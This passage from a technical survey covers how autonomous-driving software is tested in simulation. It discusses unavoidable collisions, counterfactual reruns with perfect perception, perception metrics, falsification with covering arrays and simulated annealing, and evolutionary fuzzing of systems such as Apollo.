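The rule "never collide" can also be too strict. Tuncali and colleagues warn that if a search controls the other vehicles, it will steer them into the ego vehicle, which may be unable to avoid them. A simple check is to calculate whether hard braking would have prevented the crash. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts objects into a car's path, counts a collision as unavoidable if no constant deceleration up to 8 m/s² prevents it. With a look-ahead time of half a second, 22% of the cases in one of its datasets and 28% in the other counted as unavoidable. At longer look-ahead times, none did. The check ignores steering, so a car might have swerved around some of these objects.

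Search methods that aim for crashes can produce far higher shares of unavoidable ones. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) compares three scenario generators in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using the simulator's built-in autopilot as the driver. By the paper's criterion, only 24%, 31% and 40% of the generators' collisions were avoidable. For the generator with the highest share, it rose from 40% to 84% when a learned driving system replaced the autopilot. The share of avoidable crashes depends on both the generator and the driving system, so a figure from one driving system does not carry over to another.

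Other collisions are avoidable but someone else's fault. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes a study that avoids having to assign fault by generating only rear-end collisions caused by the ego vehicle. Another study uses formal rules for safe distances to reward the search when the ego vehicle acts improperly. Researchers have made the same change to the reward in adaptive stress testing. However, fault doesn't determine whether a collision was avoidable. The pedestrian in Tempe was crossing away from a crosswalk, but the car could have stopped in time with a correct prediction.

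### Re-running the test with perfect perception

Once testers know that the ego vehicle should have avoided a crash, they have to find out which part of the vehicle failed. A quick method is to look for a perception error just before the impact. Tuncali and colleagues wrote a requirement that is violated when a collision happens shortly after the sensors miss a visible object or badly misplace it. Of 195 scenarios with a pedestrian crossing in front of parked cars, 67 had a collision and 67 violated this requirement. Every violation includes a collision, so these must have been the same 67 runs.

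Tuncali and colleagues acknowledge that this is still only a correlation. In the fastest scenarios, the car was travelling at 30 m/s and was 42 m away when the pedestrian was directly in front of it. Braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed 64 m to stop, so some of these crashes might have happened even with perfect perception.

The direct way to check whether perception caused a crash is to rerun the scenario with the true object list in place of the perceived one. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) does this for each component in turn, using the simulator's ground-truth data to generate the output an ideal component would have produced. If the crash no longer happens, the tool attributes it to the component that was replaced. On a benchmark of real bugs and injected faults, the tool always identified the right component,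 and in over 98% of cases it identified the exact message that caused the failure.

Such bugs have a known location, which makes them easier to attribute than a crash like the one in Tempe, where correcting either perception or the predictor could have been enough. A tester who tries only perfect perception will blame perception, and one who tries only a corrected predictor will blame prediction. It takes both runs to reveal an interaction:

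| Perfect perception prevents the crash | Corrected control software prevents the crash | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | perception |
| no | yes | control |
| yes | yes | interaction: correcting either is enough |
| no | no | faults in both, or an unavoidable crash |

A last run with both corrected separates the two possibilities in the bottom row.

The comparison can mislead in other ways. The simulator's object list may include a pedestrian whom no sensor could detect because she is hidden behind a van. If the perfect run uses that list, the car brakes for her early, and perception is wrongly blamed for missing her. The list should contain only objects that are visible to the sensors. Perfect perception can also hide a weakness in the control software. If the car crashes after perception lapses for a tenth of a second, the planner is fragile, but the perfect run has no lapse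 and therefore no crash to reveal this.

The two runs can also differ in timing. If a ghost object made the car brake early in the original run, the car will reach the crossing sooner in the run with perfect perception, perhaps before the pedestrian steps out. To avoid this problem, *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020), which changes the planner instead of perception, restarts the simulation only shortly before the crash. But most of the systems that Li and colleagues tested could pass a manoeuvre when started at its beginning and fail it when started partway through, so a restart alone can change the outcome.

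When perception errors are random, comparing one run with errors to one run without them proves little, so testers should compare crash rates over many runs. If a car crashes in 150 of 500 runs with a perception error model and in 10 of 500 with perfect perception, the errors account for most of the crashes.

*ROCAS* (2024) avoids the need for an ideal component by changing the scene. In one crash of the Apollo software, moving the other car half a metre prevented the collision. Comparing the two runs then pointed to perception as the module whose output deviated. In other crashes, the method traced the cause to a planning setting, such as the distance at which the car yields.

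### What average detection scores predict

Closed-loop tests are slow, so developers would like to predict how safely a car will drive from its detector's average score. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 lidar detectors into the same driving system and ran each on 36 routes in CARLA. Testing one detector took three days, compared with about four minutes to calculate its scores. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar comparison from their earlier work. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with collisions, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

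| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| nuScenes detection score, which adds errors in position, size, direction and speed | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision with more weight on nearby objects | 0.955 | |
| nuScenes detection score combined with a safety measure | | 0.925 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | |

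These correlations are stronger than critics of average scores might expect. But they may make the scores look better than they are, because Schreier and colleagues included each of eight designs twice, once after half its training, and detectors that differ widely in quality are easier to rank. All 16 detectors also worked with the same planner. Surprisingly, the score based on the planner's output did worst, perhaps because many changes to a path are harmless.

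A score that ranks detectors well can still give almost no information about whether a particular drive is safe. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) tuned a driving system until 100 random samples from a perception error model caused no collisions in any of their scenarios. They then searched for errors that would cause a crash while keeping the detection score as high as possible. In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection among 390, together with position errors averaging 6 cm, caused a crash with a detection score of 0.98 out of 1. Most such crashes disappeared when the researchers varied the errors slightly at random, so these crashes depend on an unlucky combination of errors, and the search does not show how often such a combination would occur.

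*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) finds no significant correlation between a planner's average path error on recordings, the usual measure, and its closed-loop driving score. A score based on short simulations had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score across eight planners. The path errors that Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured under image noise are therefore weak evidence about crashes.

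### Weighting errors by their consequences

A better detection score would weight each error by the harm it can do. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger et al., 2025) weights objects by their speed, direction, distance, size and the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together. Liao and colleagues' safety measure checks whether the predicted box covers the real object as seen from the car, and whether it places the object too far away. The distance check matters because overestimating the distance to a truck by 1 m can cause a crash, while underestimating it by 1 m makes the ride somewhat less comfortable.

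Liao and colleagues also used this idea in training. They penalised an end-to-end driving model more heavily for failing to cover the near side of an object. The model's collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while its ordinary detection score dropped slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. The test was open-loop, however, so the car never carried out the model's plans.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express the harm in physical units. For a missed object, they calculate the braking needed to avoid it. If the object moves at constant speed, this is

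a = Δv² / (2 (R − Δv · t_react))

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t_react the reaction time. The highest value while the object goes undetected is its score, and 4 m/s² or more counts as critical. Take the car from the stopping example, which approaches a stationary pedestrian at 15 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 s. If she becomes visible at 30 m and perception misses her for one second, the required braking reaches 10.7 m/s², more than the car can manage. If she becomes visible at 60 m, it reaches only 2.8 m/s².

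The score for a ghost object is the average braking it requires multiplied by how long it lasts. One ghost never required more than 1.6 m/s² of braking, but it lasted 19 s, so it could have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s (26 km/h).

On two datasets of recorded drives, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds. Of the missed objects that required more than 3 m/s², about a third had a time to collision above 4 s, which would normally count as safe. But the calculation doesn't account for lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars it marked as critical in nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. For many of them, the long time to collision was probably right. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to pick out errors worth examining, not to replace closed-loop tests.

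## Searching for violations of formal requirements with the neural network in the loop

Falsification means searching for a run that violates a stated requirement. Proving that no such run exists is usually infeasible for a simulated car that drives with a neural network. Tuncali and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that mixes continuous motion with discrete decisions always meets a requirement. A search can still find a counterexample, which engineers can replay and debug. If it finds none, the car may still violate the requirement in a run that the search didn't test.

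Two early methods run the real perception network during the search. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) presents Sim-ATAV, a tool that simulates the complete car for every candidate scenario. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) presents a method that first identifies the situations where a perception error could matter, then searches for errors only in those situations.

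### Covering every pair of values

The 2018 test scenario for Sim-ATAV is a one-way street with parked cars on both sides and a vehicle waiting at a crosswalk. A pedestrian walks out between two cars, crosses to the far lane and turns back. Thirteen properties of the scene are discrete: the colours and models of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there is fog. The other three are continuous: the pedestrian's speed and the starting positions of the ego vehicle and one other car.

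The network's errors depend on combinations of colours. In one set of images from the 2019 study, the network detected both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When the car and the trousers were both white, it missed the car. With a different model of white car, it detected the car and missed the pedestrian. A tester who changed one property at a time could easily and wrongly conclude that white cars are the problem.

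Testing all combinations is impossible, so Sim-ATAV uses a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values for any t variables occurs at least once. The number t is the array's strength, and an array of strength 2 covers all pairs. The table shows a small array published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applied here to driving conditions.

| Test | Parked car | Trousers | Weather | Light |
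|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | white | white | clear | day |
| 2 | white | blue | fog | dusk |
| 3 | blue | white | fog | dusk |
| 4 | blue | blue | clear | dusk |
| 5 | blue | blue | fog | day |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs, so five tests do the work of sixteen as far as pairs are concerned.

The reduction in the number of tests grows quickly with the number of variables and values. Five variables with four values each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Any two of these variables have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, and each test contains only one of them, so covering every pair takes at least 16 tests. Sixteen are enough if every pair occurs exactly once. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) describes this arrangement, called an orthogonal array, as the balanced special case of a covering array.

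For the street scene, Tuncali and colleagues limited each continuous variable to four values. The 16 variables then have 31.25 billion possible combinations, but 47 tests cover all 2,562 pairs of values.

### Improving on the best test with simulated annealing

A covering array samples only a few speeds and positions. Sim-ATAV therefore takes the most promising test from the array and keeps its colours, models and fog. It then uses simulated annealing, a random search method, to vary the continuous properties and change the robustness value (the margin by which a run satisfies or violates its requirement).

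In its standard form, simulated annealing makes a small random change to the current scenario and simulates the result. If the score improves, the search continues from the new scenario. If the score gets worse by Δ, the search still moves there with probability

p = e^(−Δ/T)

where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. Suppose that a lower robustness value is better and that a change raises it from 0.4 to 0.9. At T = 1 the search accepts the change with a probability of 0.61, and at T = 0.1 with a probability of 0.007. It can therefore leave a poor region early on and settle into a good one later.

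Gradient descent would need fewer runs, but it doesn't suit this problem. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that robustness is in general neither smooth nor convex, because it consists of nested minima and maxima over the output of a complicated simulation. A perception network makes robustness even less smooth, since a slight change in camera angle can make the network miss an object it had detected.

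In one test from the array, the network failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it. Annealing kept the colours and vehicle models and changed only the positions and the walking speed, until the same detection failure led to a rear-end collision.

The 2018 study minimised the absolute value of the robustness to find runs in which the car only just missed something or touched it at very low speed. Tuncali and colleagues call these glancing cases. They lie on the border between safe and unsafe behaviour, where a small change to the software could alter the outcome. The study did not search for the worst crashes because the controller was so simple that crashes were easy to find, and because high-speed crashes are often ones that no controller could have prevented. The drawback is that the search moves away from severe crashes, even avoidable ones.

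### What Sim-ATAV found

The 2018 version had only a front camera. SqueezeDet, a small object-detection network trained on real driving images and then on images from the simulator, drew boxes around vehicles and pedestrians. The controller estimated their positions from the size and location of the boxes. When it predicted a collision, it braked at full strength, and if little time remained, it also steered away.

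Tuncali and colleagues compared three ways of using 200 simulations and repeated each 20 times. On average, purely random testing came least close to a glancing case, where robustness is zero. Using 47 simulations for the covering array and 153 for random speeds and positions came closer, and replacing those 153 random simulations with annealing came closest. The comparison covers one street scene and measures closeness to zero robustness, so it does not show which method finds the most failures or the most varied ones.

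In 2019 they added lidar and radar, and searched for outright violations of several requirements. They raised the array's strength to 3 for the variables they considered most important (the car's speed and position in its lane, the pedestrian's speed, and the model of the parked car), which produced 195 tests. They then started annealing from the passing tests with the lowest robustness.

| Scenario and requirement | Sensors used | Violations in the array | Violations found by annealing |
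|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses: no collision | camera | 67 of 195 | 5 in 300 runs |
| Pedestrian crosses: visible objects detected in time | camera | 65 of 195 | 8 in 300 runs |
| Pedestrian crosses: no collision soon after a perception error | camera | 67 of 195 | 12 in 300 runs |
| Left turn while another car runs a red light: no collision soon after a perception error | camera, lidar, radar | not used | 1 after 58 runs |
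| Two cars turn left from opposite directions: no needless or repeated hard braking | camera, lidar | not used | 1 after 232 runs |

In the pedestrian scenario, a third of the array's tests ended in a collision, whereas fewer than 2% of the annealing runs found a new one. Annealing had the harder task, because it started from scenarios that the car had passed. But the study has no random baseline for this scenario, and given the array's high collision rate, 300 random tests might well have found more crashes.

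Luck also seems to have played a large part. The 12 failures in the third row are collisions soon after a perception error, so they also violate the requirement in the first row. But the search for collisions of any kind found only 5 in the same number of runs.

At the intersection, searching only for collisions would have turned up many in which the other car was too fast to avoid, so the search also required a perception error shortly before the crash. In the failure it found, the software misjudged the oncoming car's position and didn't predict a collision until it was too late to brake. The last scenario rarely leads to a crash, so the researchers used it to look for uncomfortable driving. The search found a run in which the car braked hard and released the brakes three times in 0.4 seconds, although the two cars were never on course to pass within half a metre of each other.

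Later methods keep the formal requirement but choose the next run differently. Elimelech and Lahijanian (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, treat the car and its test environment as one large system and plan a route for that system towards a violation, much as a robot plans a route to a goal. On a simulated car that avoids obstacles, this did better than the alternatives they tried. FalsifyAI, a tool described in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), alternates between trying inputs that activate the network in new ways and making small changes that reduce robustness. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* uses a language model to choose the inputs, which in its running example are the throttle and brake signals for an automatic transmission. The networks in the first two works are controllers, not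 perception networks, so these results don't show how much the newer methods would reduce the number of simulations on a problem like Sim-ATAV's.

### Combinations that pairwise tests miss

A pairwise array is certain to include a white car in fog and a pedestrian in black trousers next to a red car, but it may not include all four properties together. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a page last updated in June 2026, describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that was caused by a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

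Four variables with five values each have 625 combinations, and Sim-ATAV's 47 tests can cover at most 47 of them, or 7.5%. Covering every combination of six such variables takes at least 15,625 tests, or about a week of computing for one scenario at the 2019 study's 40 seconds per simulation. A company with many computers could do this, but not for every new software version.

The strength needed depends on how many factors it takes to cause a failure. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* reports that single values caused about 40% of failures in a web server, pairs of values another 30%, and combinations of three or fewer almost 90% in total. NIST says that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six factors and recommends testing all combinations of five to seven.

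These figures come largely from conventional programs, where a failure often depends on a few explicit conditions in the code. A neural network has no such conditions, and its output depends on every pixel, so there is no obvious reason why six factors should be the limit. But there is some encouraging evidence from driving. In a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues that NIST quotes, arrays of strength 3 found every type of fault in the driving systems tested, while random and search-based testing did not do so in all experiments.

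A covering array can't reveal a failure that depends on a parameter the tester left out. Sim-ATAV varied the colour of the pedestrian's clothes but not, for instance, the height of the sun. Annealing doesn't solve this, because it changes only the continuous variables, and only for the few combinations of colours and models that already looked promising.

### A perfect detector and one that is always wrong

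Sim-ATAV has to simulate a whole drive to test one scenario, even if perception makes no difference to the outcome. Dreossi and colleagues avoid much of this work by analysing the network separately from the rest of the car. There are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels that the network could receive, while the behaviour of the rest of the car may depend on as little as its starting speed and its distance from an obstacle.

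They therefore first replace the network with two imaginary ones. One always classifies the image correctly, and the other always gets it wrong. Simulating the car with each of them produces two sets of starting conditions:

- U⁺, in which the car is safe with the perfect network
- U⁻, in which the car is safe with the always-wrong network

The region of uncertainty is what remains of U⁺ after removing U⁻:

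U_rou = U⁺ \ U⁻

The car crashes outside U⁺ even with perfect perception, because the control software fails or the situation is impossible to handle. The method assumes that perception errors do no harm inside U⁻, so the real network is worth testing only in the region of uncertainty.

The next step is to examine the network on its own, without simulating the car. Dreossi and colleagues generated pictures of a car on a desert highway, varying its position from left to right, its distance, and the brightness of the image. They chose 1,000 combinations with a low-discrepancy sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling does. The Halton sequence, for example, begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, with each new point falling into a gap left by the earlier ones.

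They interpolated the network's outputs to build a simple map that predicts where in this three-dimensional space the network fails to recognise the car. On 300 further pictures, the map's predictions matched the network's outputs in 91% of cases for AlexNet and 83% for Inception-v3, two general-purpose image classifiers. The map also showed that AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane but often missed them in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training data included few such pictures.

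The final step simulates the complete car with the real network, using the starting conditions and pictures that look dangerous. A case counts as a failure only if the car violates the requirement in this simulation.

### The emergency-braking experiment

Dreossi and colleagues applied the method to a simulated emergency braking system. The car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 m away, and the requirement is that the distance between them stays above zero. Radar measures the distance exactly, but only within 30 m. Beyond that, the system depends on AlexNet to recognise the vehicle in the camera image and put the brakes on alert. The region of uncertainty therefore lies entirely beyond 30 m.

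The map of AlexNet's errors pointed to dim pictures with the vehicle in the middle of the road. The table shows three of the resulting failures and, for two of them, what happened when the researchers moved the vehicle to one side.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Vehicle's position in the picture | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | middle | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | middle | −23.86 |
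| 27 mph | 45 m | far right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | middle | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | far left | 12.41 |

Speed and distance were the same within each pair, so the crash depended on whether AlexNet recognised the vehicle. Other misclassifications were harmless. Starting at 28 mph and 50 m away, for example, the car still stopped in time, with a robustness of 9.93. Inception-v3 misclassified an isolated picture of a car less than 5 m away, but this made no difference because the braking system doesn't use the camera at that distance.

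The size of the failures suggests that AlexNet was not the only problem. The robustness value here is a distance, so −24.60 means the simulated car ended up almost 25 m beyond the front of the obstacle. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), a car that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 7 m/s² stops within about 12 m, and the radar gave an exact reading from 30 m away. A better controller could therefore have avoided the crash without the camera. Dreossi and colleagues ran the perfect and the always-wrong network with only one controller, so the experiment shows when this controller needs the camera, but not whether a better one would also need it.

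A second experiment used a driving simulator from the online school Udacity and a small network that the researchers trained to recognise cows on the road. The network reached 95% accuracy on validation images. The researchers varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of failures and an isolated one. In most of the simulations with these images, the car hit the cow. They skipped the perfect and always-wrong networks and searched directly for the trained network's errors, so this experiment doesn't test the idea of a region of uncertainty.

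### Whether two extremes cover everything in between

The method assumes, not always correctly, that a car that is safe with both perfect perception and perception that is always wrong is safe with anything in between. One counterexample uses the car from the stopping example, which is 5 m long, travels at 15 m/s, reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 7 m/s². A pedestrian is visible 30 m ahead and steps into the car's path after 2.5 s.

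| Perception | What the car does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Detects her at once | stops after 20.6 m | safe |
| Never detects her | has passed her after 2.33 s | safe |
| Detects her after 1 s | brakes late and is crossing her path from 2.2 to 3.0 s | collision |

A late detection is worse here than none, because braking keeps the car in her path for longer. The car passes with either extreme detector, so this scenario falls outside the region of uncertainty and the method never tests it. The crash in Tempe points to the same weakness. Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's past positions whenever her label changed, so one constant wrong label might have done less harm than switching between several.

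*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin et al., 2021) examines a related assumption, that starting farther from an obstacle or at a lower speed is always safer. It gives an exception for distance and another for speed. In the first, a car travels at 11 m/s and its detector works better at close range. The car has a 31.5% chance of avoiding a collision if it starts 13 m from the obstacle, but only a 29.6% chance if it starts 14 m away. In the second, the system brakes gently when the car is more than 11 m from the obstacle and hard when it is closer. A car that starts at 9 m/s is then safer than one that starts at 8 m/s, because it reaches the hard-braking zone sooner.

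Such exceptions seem to be uncommon. In a small model of emergency braking, Cleaveland and colleagues compared 17 pairs of states, and the assumption held without exception in 15. The other two were probably close to a threshold at which the controller changes its braking. This is a problem for a search for borderline cases, which will spend much of its time near such thresholds. The assumption is still in use. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) relies on a similar ordering of states by risk to choose the most cautious interpretation of what a car perceives.

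In falsification, a wrong assumption can make the method miss failures but not report false ones, because the final simulation uses the real network. Dreossi and colleagues also hoped to extend the method to proofs of safety, which a missed failure would invalidate.

Three papers from 2025 replace the two extremes with models of the network's observed behavior. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* measures the network's errors separately for each environmental condition, such as bright or dark light, and combines the resulting probability models with a model of the rest of the system. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* adds confidence intervals, so that a model fitted to limited data is conservative, and tests this on emergency braking with the detector YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification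 of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* lets the bound on the error vary with the car's state, whereas older methods assumed the worst case at every moment.

These verification methods estimate or bound the probability of failure rather than only searching for examples of it. *ScenicProver* (2025) combines proofs about some components with tests of others. For two example systems, it obtained a stronger guarantee from the same number of tests, provided that its assumptions about the components hold. The guarantees are only as good as the data and assumptions about perception, so a guarantee based on measurements in daylight and darkness does not cover snow.

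### After the network changes

Both teams suggested using the failures they found to retrain the network. This may fix those failures and cause others. A "negative flip" is an image that the old network classified correctly and the new one does not. *FlipGuard* (2024) traces the term to work by Yan and colleagues in 2021. Suppose a network makes 50 errors on 1,000 images before retraining and 30 afterwards. If 20 of the 30 are negative flips, retraining has fixed 40 errors and introduced 20, and any of the 20 could occur in a situation where the planner has no margin for error.

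Developers can't easily prevent an updated network from making new errors. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried to update a network trained on car images at Fujitsu without making it worse on one class. They suppressed the new errors only after adapting the repair method's objective to that class, and they note that data-driven updates are hard to control. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026) warns that repeatedly retraining a network on known failures can make it forget what it learned earlier.

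The two methods differ in how much testers must redo after the network is retrained. Sim-ATAV's results all depend on the network, so testers have to run the covering array and the annealing again. In compositional falsification, the region of uncertainty depends only on the control software, so it remains valid and testers repeat only the search for misclassified images and the final simulations. If the control software changes instead, they can keep the map of the network's errors but have to recompute the region of uncertainty.

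Rerunning only the scenarios that failed before is not enough to test an updated network, especially if the developers trained it on images from those scenarios. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) turns a failure into a family of related tests. It identifies the pattern that caused the failure, varies the scenario around that pattern, and checks whether each new failure has the same cause or only looks similar. After an update, engineers can rerun these tests to see whether the weakness is gone or has only moved to slightly different conditions. The tests cover only known weaknesses, so engineers still need a new search to find any that retraining introduced.

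## Evolutionary search and fuzzing of complete driving systems

Simulated annealing improves one scenario at a time, while a genetic algorithm works on a group of scenarios, keeping the most dangerous ones and combining their features to make new ones. The genetic algorithm needs only a score for each run, so testers can use it on a complete driving system without knowing anything about its code.

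### How scenarios evolve

The tester encodes each scenario as a list of values, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's walking speed and the density of the fog. The algorithm generates random lists as the first generation, simulates them all and scores each run with a fitness function, which can be any graded measure of danger. It then selects parents. In tournament selection, it draws a few scenarios at random and takes the one with the best score. In roulette selection, a scenario's chance of selection is proportional to its fitness, so scenarios with scores of 60, 30 and 10 have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. Weak scenarios therefore sometimes get selected, which is useful if they contain a dangerous feature that the others lack.

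Crossover builds a child from parts of two parents, and mutation changes some values at random. The car from the stopping example shows how this can help:

| Scenario | Speed | Pedestrian first visible at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 15 m/s | 45 m | stops 24.4 m short |
| Parent B | 10 m/s | 20 m | stops 9.9 m short |
| Child after crossover | 15 m/s | 20 m | hits at 2.8 m/s |
| Same child after mutation | 15 m/s | 18 m | hits at 6.0 m/s |

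Both parents are safe, but a child that combines A's speed with B's short sight distance crashes. The children form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing. A fuzzer feeds a program altered inputs, keeps those that produce interesting results, and alters them again. It identifies these inputs using feedback, which is often a record of which parts of the code ran. For a driving system, the inputs are scenarios, and the feedback may be a safety score or the number of objects that perception missed. Many driving fuzzers use a genetic algorithm to decide which scenarios to keep, but a fuzzer can also work by mutation alone.

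### A pedestrian in front of Apollo

Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, used a genetic algorithm to make Apollo 6.0 hit a pedestrian who crosses from the right. They ran the tests in SVL, also known as LGSVL. Each parameter is a number N between −1 and +1, which the program converts to a real value S:

S = R_min + (N + 1)(R_max − R_min) / 2

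If the time of day may vary from 7:00 to 17:00, for example, N = 0.5 means 14:30. The other parameters are the points along the pedestrian's path, the speed and colour of each road user, and the weather. The algorithm tries to make the following score as low as possible:

E = (sum of distances to other road users over all time steps) − (distance travelled) − 1000 × (number of collisions)

The second term favours runs in which the car travels some distance. The algorithm uses tournament selection and mutates with a probability of 95%. Ebadi and colleagues left out crossover because it could disturb the order of the values, although swapping only values in the same position would have avoided this.

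Adding up the distances can mislead the search. Suppose two runs each have 100 time steps and the car travels equally far in both. A run with a collision and an average distance of 25 m from the pedestrian adds 2,500 − 1,000 = 1,500 to the score. A harmless run with an average distance of 12 m adds only 1,200, so it ranks as more dangerous.

The budget was 200 simulations of about ten seconds each, or roughly half an hour. The genetic algorithm found about twice as many collisions as random testing with the same budget. Its failures were also more varied. The average distance between one failure's parameters and those of the others ranged from 4.1 to 4.7, compared with 3.2 to 4.2 for random testing.

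The study shows that evolutionary search can find weaknesses in the control software faster than random testing. Despite the paper's title, it did not test pedestrian detection, because the simulator sent Apollo the true object list. Fog, darkness and dark clothes therefore could not make Apollo miss the pedestrian. These parameters still count towards the measured variety, so two otherwise identical crashes with different shirt colours count as different failures.

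Many of the collisions also did not recur when Ebadi and colleagues repeated the run with the same settings. Apollo does not always behave the same way, and the simulator became slower and less responsive over a long series of tests. Unrepeatable collisions are a particular problem for a genetic algorithm, because it may breed new scenarios from one that led to a crash only by chance. Simulating each promising scenario several times would reduce the problem but leave fewer runs for new scenarios.

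### Starting from what perception misses

Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran Apollo 7.0 with its real detection networks on simulated camera and lidar data. Their fuzzer, SimsV, starts with ten scenes, each containing one randomly generated obstacle. It takes a scene from a queue and makes one of six changes: it adds an obstacle, removes one, swaps two, moves one by a metre, changes one's speed or turns one by 90°. It simulates the new scene for five seconds and compares Apollo's object list with the true one. The new scene replaces the old one in the queue if it scores better.

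Pham and colleagues tried two scores. The first counts the detection-network neurons that the new scene activates and the old one did not, in the hope that new activity will expose untested behaviour. The second is the average number of obstacles that Apollo misses. They ran 1,200 rounds, 300 in each of four setups: the neuron score with the camera alone, with lidar alone and with both sensors, and the missed-obstacle score with both sensors.

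With both sensors and the neuron score, Apollo missed at least 40% of the obstacles in half of the rounds. The median detection rate per round was 80% of frames for cars but only 30% for pedestrians. All the obstacles were within 56 m, inside the sensors' range. A detection counted only if Apollo labelled the obstacle correctly, so a pedestrian labelled as a car counted as missed.

The second stage checks whether these errors matter. Pham and colleagues picked rounds with missed or ghost obstacles close to the car's path and let the existing scene run for up to 45 seconds, without building new traffic around the weakness. SimsV thus looks for perception errors first and then for their consequences, whereas Dreossi and colleagues' compositional method first looks for situations in which an error could matter.

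Eight of the longer runs ended in a collision, one in a stop for an object that did not exist, and four in the wrong lane or away from the destination. The paper gives the total as 11 rounds, but these categories add up to 13. The last four runs had no collisions, so there must have been at least 12 different runs. The paper does not report how many rounds were extended, so the share that turned out to be harmful is unknown.

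In one collision, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the street and turned left into it. When the researchers replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, Apollo avoided the collision. The perception module also detected the simulator's turkey unreliably.

In another, Apollo detected a pedestrian when it first planned its path, but then lost her for several frames. The gap was dangerous because Apollo replanned during it and ignored her in the new path. Its detection of her became stable only half a second before impact, too late to brake. In the four seconds before that, it had detected her in only 45% of frames.

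Planning also contributed to the wrong-lane runs. Apollo detected a pedestrian late and slowed down, but then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting, and in one case it hit the kerb.

It is unclear how much the guidance helped. After 300 scenes, the share of neurons activated in the lidar network had risen only from 81% to 83%, and activating more neurons did not lead to more missed obstacles. Pham and colleagues did not compare guidance by either score with random mutation.

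### Changing how the traffic drives

SimsV searches for errors in the object list, whereas AV-Fuzzer searches for other vehicles' manoeuvres that endanger the car. In *AV-FUZZER* (2020), Li, Li and colleagues encode a scenario as a sequence of manoeuvres for each vehicle, such as accelerating or changing lanes. Crossover swaps a whole vehicle between two scenarios, and mutation replaces a single manoeuvre. The fitness function uses the lowest value during the run of

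δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking. At 15 m/s and 3 m/s², the car needs 37.5 m. With 50 m of clear road, δ is 12.5 m, and with 30 m it is −7.5 m. Unlike a plain distance, this score takes speed into account, and a single dangerous moment is enough to lower it.

AV-Fuzzer adds two steps to the genetic algorithm. When it finds a near miss, it pauses the main search and runs several generations on variants of that scenario, with twice the normal mutation rate. When the score stops improving, it restarts with new scenarios. To choose these, it generates 1,000 random candidates and keeps those whose vehicle paths differ most from everything it has tried. This comparison takes little compute because it needs no simulation.

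The researchers gave each method ten hours on a freeway and ten on an urban road, using Apollo 3.5:

| Method | Violations on the freeway | Violations on the urban road |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 |
| Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning | 3 | 2 |
| Random manoeuvres | 0 | 1 |

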